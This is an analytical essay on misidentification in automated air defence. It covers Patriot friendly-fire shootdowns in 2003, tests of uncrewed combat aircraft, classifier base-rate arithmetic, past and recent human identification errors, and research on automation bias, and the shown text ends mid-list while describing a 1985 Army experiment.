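Patriot crews were using automatic lock by the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In less than two weeks, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets and locked on to a third.

| | RAF Tornado, 22 March | US Air Force F-16, 24 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Anti-radiation missile | Hostile | Ballistic missile |
| Operating mode | Largely automatic procedures, but the crew launched | Automatic | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
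| Time available | About a minute, or under ten seconds | Unknown | Seconds |
| Crew's action | Fired in self-defence | Had taken cover | Brought the launchers to ready |
| Result | Two crew members killed | Jet disabled the Patriot's radar; nobody hurt | Pilot killed |

A Patriot missile hit an RAF Tornado at almost 18,000 feet, just as the aircraft began its descent to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the Patriot battery had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar. The computer's criteria covered many different anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado descending towards its base met them. The RAF's board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq actually had. The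 mistake therefore goes back to criteria that somebody chose before the war.

The computer also treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile. The ground crew had checked the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 before the flight, but there is no firm evidence that it replied to any interrogation during the mission. The board thought the most likely cause was a failed power supply, which the cockpit instruments might not have shown. The battery could have interrogated the aircraft in the unencrypted Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and had poor information about what else was in the sky.

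The crew launched the missile that brought down the Tornado, the only aircraft the RAF lost in the war. The board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the causes, by which it means that the battery was working apart from its headquarters. It is uncertain how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry gives about one minute and Hawley less than ten seconds, though the two figures may start from different moments, such as when the symbol first appeared and when the system recommended a shot. The difference matters because the board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed. A minute was long enough to wait for that, at least for a crew that had learned to doubt the symbol.

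When a Patriot battery locked its radar on an F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile and disabled the radar. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the radar had wrongly identified the jet as a foe while the battery was running on automatic because the crew had taken cover. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), a weaker source, adds that the crew were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire. It also suggests that the software picked up the jet's IFF signal, which might explain why the battery had not fired. Either way, a crew cannot veto an automatic decision when nobody is at the controls.

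This incident also shows that a false lock can start a fight between friendly forces even if the operator would never have approved a shot. A fighter pilot can detect the radar but has no way of knowing whether the people operating it will approve. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot may have taken the Patriot for an Iraqi battery, and was right to fire. Other allied crews dropped chaff (strips that confuse radar), manoeuvred hard, and called the AWACS aircraft to get a Patriot to break its lock, according to the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth in The National Interest's *Fact*.

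**The F/A-18** was one of a pair flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had wanted a second look before any launch, so they ordered batteries to leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. This added an approval step, but it relied on a switch that already had another purpose. When a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare. The battery obeyed, and the system, still in automatic mode, fired.

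The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) cites a US Central Command summary that gives a different version, in which headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. If that summary is right, people did approve the shot, whereas in Hawley's account they approved it without realizing it.

There was no Iraqi missile. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, suspected that neighbouring batteries had been picking up each other's radar signals. The Patriot's newer interceptor has to hit its target directly and uses its own seeker for the last part of the flight. In Hawley's account, the seeker searched for the supposed ballistic missile and found the jet instead.

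Two batteries and the headquarters had classified the track as a missile, and each report made the other crews more confident. But the reports came from the same type of system, and possibly from the same interference, so they added much less evidence than the crews assumed.

### The battery that held its fire

A second battery faced a similar decision that night and got it right. According to *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an account based on unnamed sources by a television reporter who had been embedded with the battalion earlier in the war, the screens of Alpha Battery, about 100 miles further south, also began showing the other F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. Alpha had orders to launch. Because it was further from the supposed missile, its officers had time to look at the flight data first, and they did not fire.

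The crew further forward could have pressed a tab to open the same data and see whether the target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone had checked. The comparison is close to an experiment, because both cases involved the same system and the same kind of mistake, but one crew had more time. It supports keeping a person in the loop whenever there is time. It also supports the argument from time, since the crew with only seconds could not check.

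The day after the shootdown, Riggs's sources say, the forward battery's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with headquarters and was allowed to fire on its own authority. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing, which was apparently the right decision, because the sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. But officers who have stopped believing the symbol might also have ignored a real missile. (None of this is easy to confirm, because the battalion's data recorders weren't working.)

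False tracks had appeared before the invasion. Riggs's team watched soldiers in a Kuwait operations centre follow what looked like an incoming missile until an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers said they had come close to shooting down a Navy F/A-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false missile tracks, but according to an internal Army briefing, nobody told the Patriot units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines.

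### Two readings of the same record

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a "substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of the engagements clearly succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths. On the friendly-fire incidents, the Defense Science Board (2005) identified these shortfalls:

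- Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown this many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, AWACS and Aegis did not reliably share or match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- The operating procedures were largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust the software. That suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every ballistic missile engaged.

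Hawley's 2007 review has a harsher number. US Patriot units carried out 11 engagements, of which nine were against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, so 18% of engagements were fratricides. The figure is correct, but 11 is a very small sample. If we treat the engagements as random draws, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The same two losses also work out at about one for every 20,000 coalition flights. A pilot would find that number more relevant, while 18% is what a commander should remember when a crew reports that it has just fired. (The next section deals with how the rarity of real targets affects such rates.)

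At first, this record seems to show that the machines had too much autonomy. SpaceNews interpreted the panel's summary this way, and the panel did ask for more operator involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. Coyle told SpaceNews that operators trusted the system's choice of targets too much, and that they could probably take a larger part in the decision without adding much time.

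On the second reading, the automation worked, but the information and training around it failed. Raytheon's spokesman said the panel had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives and did not want the accidents to slow future operations. The panel's first two findings fit this reading, as does the RAF board's conclusion that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

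Raytheon's defence that the system "performed as designed" is weak, because the design itself misclassified jets as missiles. Hawley found that operational tests had already revealed these classification problems. Later software upgrades did not fully fix them, and crew training did not cover them. The Army's board of inquiry criticised that training as "rote drills".

Each reading explains some incidents better than others. In the Tornado case, a person made the final decision, so requiring approval would have changed nothing unless that person also had a reason to hesitate. A working transponder or narrower criteria would have saved the aircraft. In the F/A-18 case, better data would have helped too, but the automatic mode turned an order to get ready into a launch. The F-16 incident is the clearest argument against automatic operation, since the missile battery's crew had left.

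One compromise is to let the system fire automatically at ballistic missiles but require approval for aircraft. This would not have saved either of the jets that Patriot shot down, because the system had classified both as missiles. Limits on automatic fire would be safer if they depended on measurements that friendly aircraft can't produce, such as a speed no jet can reach, instead of on the system's classification. However, interference can corrupt measurements too.

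Taking the firing decision away from the batteries also carries risks. After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' permission to fire, even in self-defence, and required specific authorisation for each shot. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order effectively took Patriot out of operation. No more missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction would have done.

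Adding people did not solve the problem by itself. The Army later tested new software with a larger command post, which was intended to give crews a better understanding of the situation before they fired. During the test, Hawley's team observed that mistaken shots at friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent. The crews had completed their training events without reaching the required standard. Hawley concluded in 2017 that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

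### Does success push people out?

Feldman and colleagues predict that if AI works well in weapons, armed forces will keep giving it more to do. They expect people to become supervisors first and finally "killswitch" operators, who can only watch an always-on system and turn it off.

Patriot's history partly fits. Its crews moved from approval to automatic mode after the 1991 Gulf War, when the system appeared to have beaten Iraq's Scud missiles. But that success was doubtful. MIT Technology Review recounts that President George H. W. Bush said Patriot had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds, while a congressional investigation concluded in 1992 that it had destroyed no more than four of 47. A reputation for success was enough to remove human approval. Human authorisation returned after two visible failures in 2003, and as of 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

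Air forces are developing uncrewed fighters, known as collaborative combat aircraft, that fly alongside crewed jets and carry their own missiles. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 air-to-air missile. People made the main decisions, although Boeing (2025), the MQ-28's manufacturer, called the engagement autonomous. A crewed F/A-18F identified and tracked the target, and an operator on an E-7A radar aircraft was in charge of the MQ-28 and authorised the shot. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) describes the MQ-28 as a "loyal wingman" to the E-7A.

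The first American shot came in July 2026, when Anduril's YFQ-44A fired at a virtual target. *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the AIM-120 missile was inert. More of the process was automated this time. According to New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026), the onboard software searched for the target, locked on and calculated the intercept course. This was automatic lock in the narrow sense, because a supervisor on the ground still gave the order to fire.

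Testing has continued quickly. In November, uncrewed jets flew in formation and practised tactics against aircraft beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). General Atomics' YFQ-42A then fired an AIM-120 at another digital target, this time from an internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

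So far, people have kept the final decision. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* states that a human operator alone decides on every weapons release from these aircraft. The tests are weak evidence against the prediction, though. Feldman and colleagues expect people to lose their role after continued success and under time pressure, and a planned shot over an empty desert involves neither. Such a shot is also little evidence about identification, because there was no airliner or friendly jet for the software to mistake for the target.

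In the same announcement, a general says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". This could mean that the pilot approves one particular target and the software handles the rest. It could also come to mean that the pilot approves an area and a type of target, as an Aegis captain can, and the software chooses which aircraft to attack. The pilot would make a decision in both cases, but would judge the specific aircraft that the missile hits only in the first.

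An operator also needs a working radio link to approve a shot. If an enemy jams the link, the uncrewed jet must either hold its fire or rely on permission given earlier. An air force that is losing jets because they hold their fire would have a strong reason to give that permission before take-off.

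## How often people and machines misidentify aircraft

Before an air force lets software fire without human approval, it needs to know how often the software would mistake a friendly or civilian aircraft for an enemy, and whether a pilot would do so less often. Supporters of automation point to human mistakes such as the Vincennes shootdown, while critics point to machine mistakes such as Patriot's classification of jets as missiles in 2003. These accidents aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because that also requires counting the aircraft that people or machines identified correctly. Even a known error rate is easy to misread when very few aircraft are hostile.

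### How 99% accuracy becomes 9%

Suppose a classifier judges 10,000 tracks, of which ten are hostile. It catches 99% of the hostile tracks and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. On average, the results are:

| | Hostile tracks | Other tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hostile | 9.9 | 99.9 |
| Not labelled hostile | 0.1 | 9,890.1 |

The classifier labels about 110 tracks "hostile", but only about ten of them are, so roughly 9% of its "hostile" labels are correct. Its overall accuracy is still 99%, but that figure is of little use here, because a classifier that never labelled anything hostile would be 99.9% accurate and would miss every enemy.

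Let *b* be the base rate, *h* the share of hostile tracks that the classifier catches, and *f* the share of other tracks that it wrongly flags. Then

right "hostile" verdicts ÷ wrong ones = [*b* / (1 − *b*)] × [*h* / *f*].

In the example this is 1/999 × 99, or about one right "hostile" verdict for every ten wrong ones. For 90% of these verdicts to be right, there must be nine right ones for each wrong one, so *h*/*f* has to be about 9,000. A classifier that still catches 99% of enemies could then wrongly flag only about one non-hostile track in 9,000. Catching every enemy at the original false-alarm rate would raise the share of correct verdicts only from 9.0% to 9.1%. To make the "hostile" label trustworthy, designers have to cut false hostiles, in this case about ninetyfold.

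The same classifier looks very different when enemies are common:

| Share of tracks that are hostile | Share of "hostile" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

So the same system can perform well during a mass raid and badly on the quiet day after it. In the 2003 Iraq war, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged. At that ratio, only about 2% of this classifier's "hostile" labels would be correct.

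A quoted error rate also needs a unit, because a manufacturer could truthfully quote the rate per assessment or per aircraft. An air-defence system reassesses each aircraft it tracks as new measurements come in. If each assessment had a one-in-10,000 chance of wrongly labelling a harmless aircraft hostile, and the assessments were independent, an aircraft assessed 100 times would have about a 1% chance of being labelled hostile at least once.

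### What the arithmetic does to each option

A lock is the worst option here because the system would aim a weapon at about 110 aircraft, and the operator would have to reject ten locks for every correct one. With automatic engagement, nobody would reject the wrong locks. By the firing rule given at the start, a 9% chance that an aircraft is an enemy justifies a shot only if letting an enemy through is about ten times as bad as hitting a friend. That might be true for a carrier in wartime, but it is hard to defend beneath a busy airway.

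Calling the aircraft by radio works much better, because it adds a second test and a false alarm does little harm. If 95% of harmless crews answer, as in the earlier example, only about five of the 100 wrongly flagged aircraft stay silent, along with ten enemies. This assumes that the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, but an electrical fault could disable an airliner's transponder and radio together.

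An alert to the operator relies on the opposite verdict, "not hostile". In the example, only about one in 99,000 of these verdicts is wrong. The error rate should be higher in use, because the example covers all traffic and enemies should be more common among the tracks that a crew is preparing to shoot. But even if half of those tracks were hostile, the verdict would be right 99% of the time if the classifier's error rates stayed the same, which is good enough for an alert.

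The danger with a ranked list is in how engineers train the classifier that produces it. A correct list would put "not hostile" first for every flagged track, at 91%. But hostile examples are scarce, so engineers may train and test the classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks. If nobody corrects for this, the list will show "hostile, 99%" for the same aircraft, which would be accurate if half the aircraft in the airspace were hostile.

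A raw data display has no classifier, so the crew has to identify the tracks itself. If it mistook one harmless track in 100 for an enemy, it would also pick out about 100 false enemies, assuming it had time to judge all 10,000 tracks. The dispute is about whether trained crews do better or worse than that.

### What a war does to the error rate

A classifier's 1% false-alarm rate would come from a test, probably with working equipment and familiar aircraft. Broken transponders alone could raise it. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 0.4% of the harmless aircraft that reply to an IFF interrogation and 30% of those that don't. If 2% of harmless aircraft don't reply, the overall rate is about 1%. If battle damage, wrong codes and jamming raise that share to 10%, the rate rises to 3.4% and only 3% of "hostile" verdicts are right. These failures also come in clusters. If the interrogator is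 faulty, as it seems to have been on Gettysburg, it can miss the replies of every friendly aircraft at once, and the classifier would then flag about 3,000 of 9,990 harmless tracks.

Encryption protects the IFF exchange from imitation. But an enemy who can't break the code can still record a valid question and retransmit it to make friendly aircraft reveal themselves, according to *Who Goes There*, the 1993 congressional report that contains the *Avoiding Fratricide* chapters. Forces therefore need new keys often, and somebody has to guard and distribute them. Some Army air-defence units in Europe complained that handling the keys was so burdensome that it stifled training with IFF.

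An enemy can try to defeat methods that need no reply, such as recognising an aircraft from its radar echo, by learning which features the classifier relies on and changing them. Defenders therefore have to protect the database of signatures as carefully as encryption keys. A leaked signature is harder to replace than a leaked key, because changing how an aircraft reflects radar takes much longer than issuing a new key. The database also needs every aircraft type in several configurations, since fuel tanks and weapons change the echo. Allies may not want to share this data about their own aircraft, and collecting it secretly could cause a diplomatic row.

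Aircraft missing from the training data cause a subtler problem. A common kind of classifier gives each type it knows a score and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

P(type) = *e*^score ÷ the sum of *e*^score over all types.

If an aircraft scores 2 for "enemy fighter", 1 for "friendly fighter" and −1 for "airliner", the formula gives "enemy fighter" 71%. An unfamiliar drone that matches all three types badly and scores five points less on each also gets 71% for "enemy fighter", because the formula uses only the differences between scores and ignores how poor the best match was. Engineers can add a rule that labels poor matches "unknown". This reflects the uncertainty better, but the crew must then identify the hardest aircraft themselves.

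Faster retraining, as in Project Overwatch, helps only after someone has recorded and labelled the new signal, so it can't help in the first encounter. Overwatch has no published error rate, so outsiders can't put real values of *h* and *f* into the formula. Hawley's figures for Patriot cover its 11 engagements in 2003, not the thousands of friendly aircraft it might have misclassified without anyone firing.

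How reliable a machine needs to be depends on its job. *Who Goes There* judges 90% reliability adequate for a last check on top of existing procedures but "disastrous" as a replacement for them. Suppose crews would mistakenly fire at ten of the 9,990 harmless aircraft. A last check that caught 90% of those mistakes would leave one, whereas a machine that replaced the crews and misjudged 10% of the harmless aircraft would identify 999 as hostile.

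### Two Black Hawks over Iraq

People misidentify aircraft even in conditions that look close to ideal. On 14 April 1994, two US F-15 pilots patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, with a clear view of their targets, mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi Hinds, which are Soviet-designed helicopters. They shot both down, killing all 26 people on board. The Air Force's investigation board blamed a chain of errors that ended with the misidentification. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of that investigation by Congress's audit agency, accepted the chain of events but corrected part of the explanation.

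The pilots tried IFF first. On the day of the shootdown, the lead pilot said that the first attempt got no reply in Mode 1 but a positive reply in Mode 4, the encrypted mode. Nine days later he testified that the positive reply had lasted only a second, and he attributed it to an equipment anomaly. Neither the board nor GAO could determine why there was no lasting Mode 4 reply. The pilot gave more weight to the silence than to the brief reply, even though a brief valid reply is much better evidence that an aircraft is friendly than silence is that it is hostile.

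The board's president blamed the missing Mode 1 replies on the helicopters, whose crews were using the code for flights outside the no-fly zone. GAO found this explanation wrong. On several attempts, the settings the pilots described should have made the F-15s display any Mode 1 or Mode 2 reply, whatever its code. An AWACS radar aircraft was receiving both kinds of reply from the helicopters at the time, continuously for two minutes. Then the fighters and helicopters came too close together on its screens for the crew to tell them apart. The F-15 pilots twice reported unknown contacts, but nobody on the AWACS told them about the Black Hawks.

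Each pilot then made a single pass to identify the helicopters by eye. By their own estimates, the lead pilot looked for three to four seconds and the wingman for two to three. The board concluded that they were too fast, too high or too far away to have much chance of seeing the markings. The Black Hawks carried fuel tanks on stub wings, where a Hind carries weapons. The lead pilot saw no Iraqi flag and no hostile behaviour, but assumed that helicopters in the middle of Iraq were Iraqi.

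The lead pilot asked his wingman for a second opinion. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he could see two helicopters. The board thought the lead pilot could reasonably have heard it as confirmation that they were Hinds. So the lead pilot got no independent judgment, though the reply probably made him more certain.

The pilots' expectations contributed substantially to the error. The F-15s were supposed to search the zone before any other aircraft entered, and the day's flight schedule listed the helicopters "as required", without times. A pilot who trusts that arrangement will assume that an unknown aircraft is almost certainly not friendly. If the pilot puts the initial chance that it is friendly at 1%, evidence that is twenty times as likely to come from a friend as from an enemy raises it to only 17%. The calculation is sound, but the starting figure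 was badly wrong, which is the reverse of the usual base-rate problem.

Software that combined the AWACS data with the F-15s' own would have had friendly replies to work with for several minutes. A classifier that relied only on the F-15s' interrogators would have had no more replies than the pilots did, and one trained only on pictures of Black Hawks without the extra tanks might have made the same visual mistake. But software would not have rushed as the pilots did. Officials told GAO that the helicopters posed no threat, and that the fighters could have flown back to Turkey, refuelled and still caught them inside the zone. The task force's commander thought the pilots rushed partly because of rivalry with F-16 pilots, two of whom were due 10 to 15 minutes later.

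### Three F-15Es over Kuwait and an F-16 near Hormuz

Much less is certain about the two incidents of 2026. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, described the first in a press release, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). CENTCOM said Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters on 2 March, local time, during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM did not say whether the shots came from the ground or the air. In October the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) still listed the three jets only as losses to friendly fire.

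The remaining details come from press reports. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* (Rogoway, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report in which three people familiar with the first accounts blamed one Kuwaiti F/A-18 that fired three missiles. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that pilots normally interrogate the other aircraft's transponder and, if they get no friendly reply, go and look. Both types of jet carry IFF, according to The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026), but it is unclear whether the F-15Es had theirs switched on. The Aviationist's *Unverified Video Showing Kuwaiti F/A-18 Engaging U.S. F-15E Raises New Questions*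 (2026) discusses an unverified video that seems to show the F/A-18 pilot flying close enough to one F-15E to recognise it by eye.

If these reports are right, this was a human error at close range, and in one respect worse than the 1994 case, because an F-15E hardly resembles anything that Iran flies. The former pilot found it perplexing. Recent drone attacks may have contributed to the error. An Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and drones were reportedly entering Kuwaiti airspace again. In training exercises analysed in *Who Goes There*, air-defence crews that had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile. In effect, they raised their estimate of the base rate of hostile aircraft. That is reasonable up to a point, but the presence of hostile drones is weak evidence that a large twin-engined fighter is also hostile.

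Even less is known about the F-16 lost on 4 December. In a preliminary statement quoted by CBS News, CENTCOM blamed another US aircraft and said little more than that the incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats against shipping and American forces. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. Arab News' *Iran’s military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash* reports that Iran's military headquarters, citing Iranian air-defence data, said another F-16 had shot it down. CENTCOM's finding does not give the other aircraft's type or explain how its crew identified the target.

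So far, neither incident is evidence about AI. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) used the Kuwait shootdown to warn about automated weapons, but it gives no evidence that AI identified the jets and acknowledges that the cause could be software, human error or both. It is also too early to classify the December case as human error, because a pilot may have misread good data, or a data link may have delivered a wrong identity that the pilot had no reason to doubt.

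### Accidents without a denominator

None of these cases shows how often people misidentify aircraft. In the letter that accompanied the 1994 board's report, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff pointed out that crews in the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident, but most of those hours involved no unknown aircraft. A useful error rate would divide the number of mistakes by the number of times a pilot met an unidentified friendly aircraft and had to decide what it was, and GAO's review does not give that second number. The number of mistakes is uncertain as well. If one Kuwaiti pilot shot down all three F-15Es, that could count as three misidentifications or as one that he acted on three times.

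Friendly-fire losses can look frequent or rare depending on the total they are compared with, and none of the figures below is an identification error rate. Friendly fire killed 35 Americans in the 1991 Gulf War, which was 24% of all US combat deaths but equivalent to less than 0.2% of the 20,000 or more enemy dead. In the war with Iran, friendly fire accounts for three of the four destroyed F-15Es on the Congressional Research Service's October list, but only three of the 81 aircraft of all types on it.

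Missed hostiles are even harder to count, because a crew that lets an enemy go may never find out. After the Gulf War, some people alleged that strict identification rules had allowed an Iraqi fighter to escape and later shoot down a US jet. The Defense Department thought a surface-to-air missile had probably shot down the jet. If the allegation were true, the escape would count as a human error of excessive caution. Comparisons between people and machines that count only friendly-fire deaths favour whichever fires less, even if it does so because it fails to identify more enemies.

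### A test on the same tracks

To settle the argument, crews and classifiers would have to judge the same recorded or simulated tracks, with only the testers knowing the true identities. Hostile tracks would have to be rare, because crews judge each aircraft partly by the last one and would judge differently in a test with an attack every few minutes than they do on duty. In St. John's 1998 experiment with Navy officers, three of the eight aircraft were probably hostile. That was fine for studying how a list affects orders, but we can learn little from it about a long watch on which almost nothing is an enemy.

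Some friendly transponders should fail, one at a time in some sessions and all at once in others. The traffic should include types missing from the classifier's training data, familiar types with unusual equipment, and enemies sending civilian codes. A separate team should get time to study both competitors and try to fool them. Half the crews could receive a false warning of an attack, to measure how much a bad briefing worsens their performance. If the classifier uses an adjustable base rate, testers should set it to match the false warning.

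The crew and the classifier also need comparable information. If the classifier received data from every sensor in the fleet while the crew watched one screen, the test would mostly measure the effect of the data link. Access to information was arguably the main difference between the AWACS and the F-15s in the 1994 case, because the friendly replies reached the AWACS but the F-15 pilots reported none that lasted. One round of testing could limit both the crew and the classifier to a single aircraft's sensors, and another could give both the combined sensor data.

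The main obstacle to such a test is the number of tracks it needs. To be 95% confident that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one harmless track in 9,000, testers would need about 27,000 independent harmless tracks without a mistake. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 99% of enemies, they would need about 300 hostile tracks without a miss, which means 300,000 tracks in total if one in 1,000 is hostile. A computer can work through these quickly, but crews judging one track a minute would need 5,000 hours, or 100 hours each for 50 crews. Testers could save time by giving the classifier extra hostile tracks in a separate run, since seeing more of them doesn't make a classifier with fixed settings more likely to call a track hostile. They couldn't do the same with crews, because a higher rate of hostile tracks would affect the crews' judgment.

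A fairer method than scoring overall accuracy is to adjust the classifier's threshold until it catches the same share of enemies as the crews, then count how many friendly and civilian aircraft each side called hostile. Testers should report that count separately for ordinary traffic, failed transponders and unfamiliar aircraft. A classifier could easily do better than the crews in ordinary traffic and worse in the other two cases, which would give a commander grounds to trust it on a normal day but not when IFF fails.

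## Whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

Making an operator approve each shot adds safety only if the operator refuses wrong verdicts more readily than right ones. The usual argument for requiring approval is that a classifier that does well in ordinary traffic but badly when IFF fails would be much safer with an operator who could tell the two situations apart.

Suppose a share *w* of the machine's "hostile" verdicts are wrong. The operator refuses a share *c* of the wrong ones and a share *s* of the right ones. Each wrong verdict refused avoids *F*, the cost of attacking a friend or civilian, and each right verdict refused incurs *M*, the cost of letting an enemy through. Approval therefore reduces the total harm when *wcF* > (1 − *w*)*sM*, or

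*c* / *s* > (1 − *w*)*M* / (*wF*).

If one in ten "hostile" verdicts is wrong, and attacking a friendly or civilian aircraft is as bad as letting an enemy go, refusals do more good than harm only if the operator refuses wrong verdicts at more than nine times the rate of right ones. An operator who refused half of 100 such verdicts at random would, on average, save five friendly or civilian aircraft and let 45 enemies go.

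Psychologists call the two ways of failing at this automation bias and algorithm aversion. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong, which lowers *c*. Algorithm aversion means rejecting advice that deserves to be followed, which raises *s*. Most of the public argument is about automation bias, but a crew that distrusts all of the machine's advice is no better at catching its mistakes than one that trusts all of it.

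### The data or the answer

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, gave 32 people an aircraft-identification task with no aid, status information about the target, a recommended identification, or both. When the aid was wrong, a recommendation hurt performance more than status information did. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found the same pattern in a simulated command-and-control task, where unreliable recommendations reduced decision accuracy more than unreliable information did. This makes sense because a person who sees the separate readings can check a wrong one against the others, which isn't possible when they see only a recommendation that combines them.

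A more recent comparison used professionals, though on a different task. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 airline pilots choose an airport to divert to in a flight simulator. Eight pilots used each version of a decision aid:

- a table of data about nearby airports, with no AI
- "continuous support", the same table with possible problems highlighted in yellow and red, which pilots could also use before anything went wrong
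- recommendations of up to three airports, which appeared only in an emergency
- continuous support during normal flight, followed by recommendations in an emergency

In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before the flight was due to land. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it had no data on traffic, and many other Hamburg flights would divert there too. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered nothing outside the table. They counted a pilot as over-reliant for choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic.

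| Version | Over-reliant pilots |
|---|---|
| Data only | 1 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

With groups this small, only the difference between recommendations and data alone was statistically significant, but that sixfold difference in risk has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.9 to 39. Hanover was also one of three airports the airline said it preferred if a pilot asked, so some pilots may have chosen it partly for that reason.

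The result is still worrying because these pilots had time to compare airports, and time pressure is the standard explanation for why people accept a recommendation without checking it. All four groups took about equally long. Two of the three pilots who set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options thought of the traffic.

Continuous support influenced pilots too, although it gave no recommendation. Berlin's runway was slightly wet, which the system highlighted in red. Pilots with the plain table mentioned this briefly or not at all, but some who saw it in red leaned towards Hanover, even though they considered Berlin's runway perfectly usable. An air-defence display that coloured low altitude red could have a similar effect, so designers who want to leave the judgment to the operator have to be careful with colour as well as labels.

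The aids did save time when there was some urgency. After a simulated engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds sooner on average than those with data alone. In a medical emergency over the sea, pilots with only recommendations decided no faster than those with the plain data table, because they had to check a suggestion they were seeing for the first time. Pilots who had used continuous support beforehand often already had a plan, which the recommendation confirmed. They decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with only recommendations, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

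A fighter pilot might benefit in the same way from following an unknown aircraft's data for several minutes before the system suggests an identity. That wouldn't help against a missile that appears over the horizon less than a minute before impact.

### When the screen fills up

The experiments so far favour showing data, but people need time to read it. The US Army studied this trade-off when Patriot was new. Chinnis, Cohen and Bresnick (1985), in *Human and Computer Task Allocation in Air Defense Systems*, noted that a Patriot officer could override the computer's identifications but was unlikely to in most cases. Some Patriot crews in Iraq behaved much as they described in 2003.

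In the experiment, 24 people recruited through schools and universities identified simulated aircraft as friendly or hostile. Each aircraft took about a minute to come within range and came with five clues. The computer used four of them, such as whether the aircraft was flying in a safe corridor, and each of these was right 60% of the time. The fifth was the side of the screen the aircraft was on, which mattered because the enemy's base was on the left. This clue was right 76% of the time, but the computer did not use it, and participants had to learn from experience how useful it was.

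Each participant worked in three modes:

- **Manual:** the participant identified every aircraft.
- **Override:** the computer labelled every aircraft, and the system destroyed those marked hostile unless the participant reversed the label.
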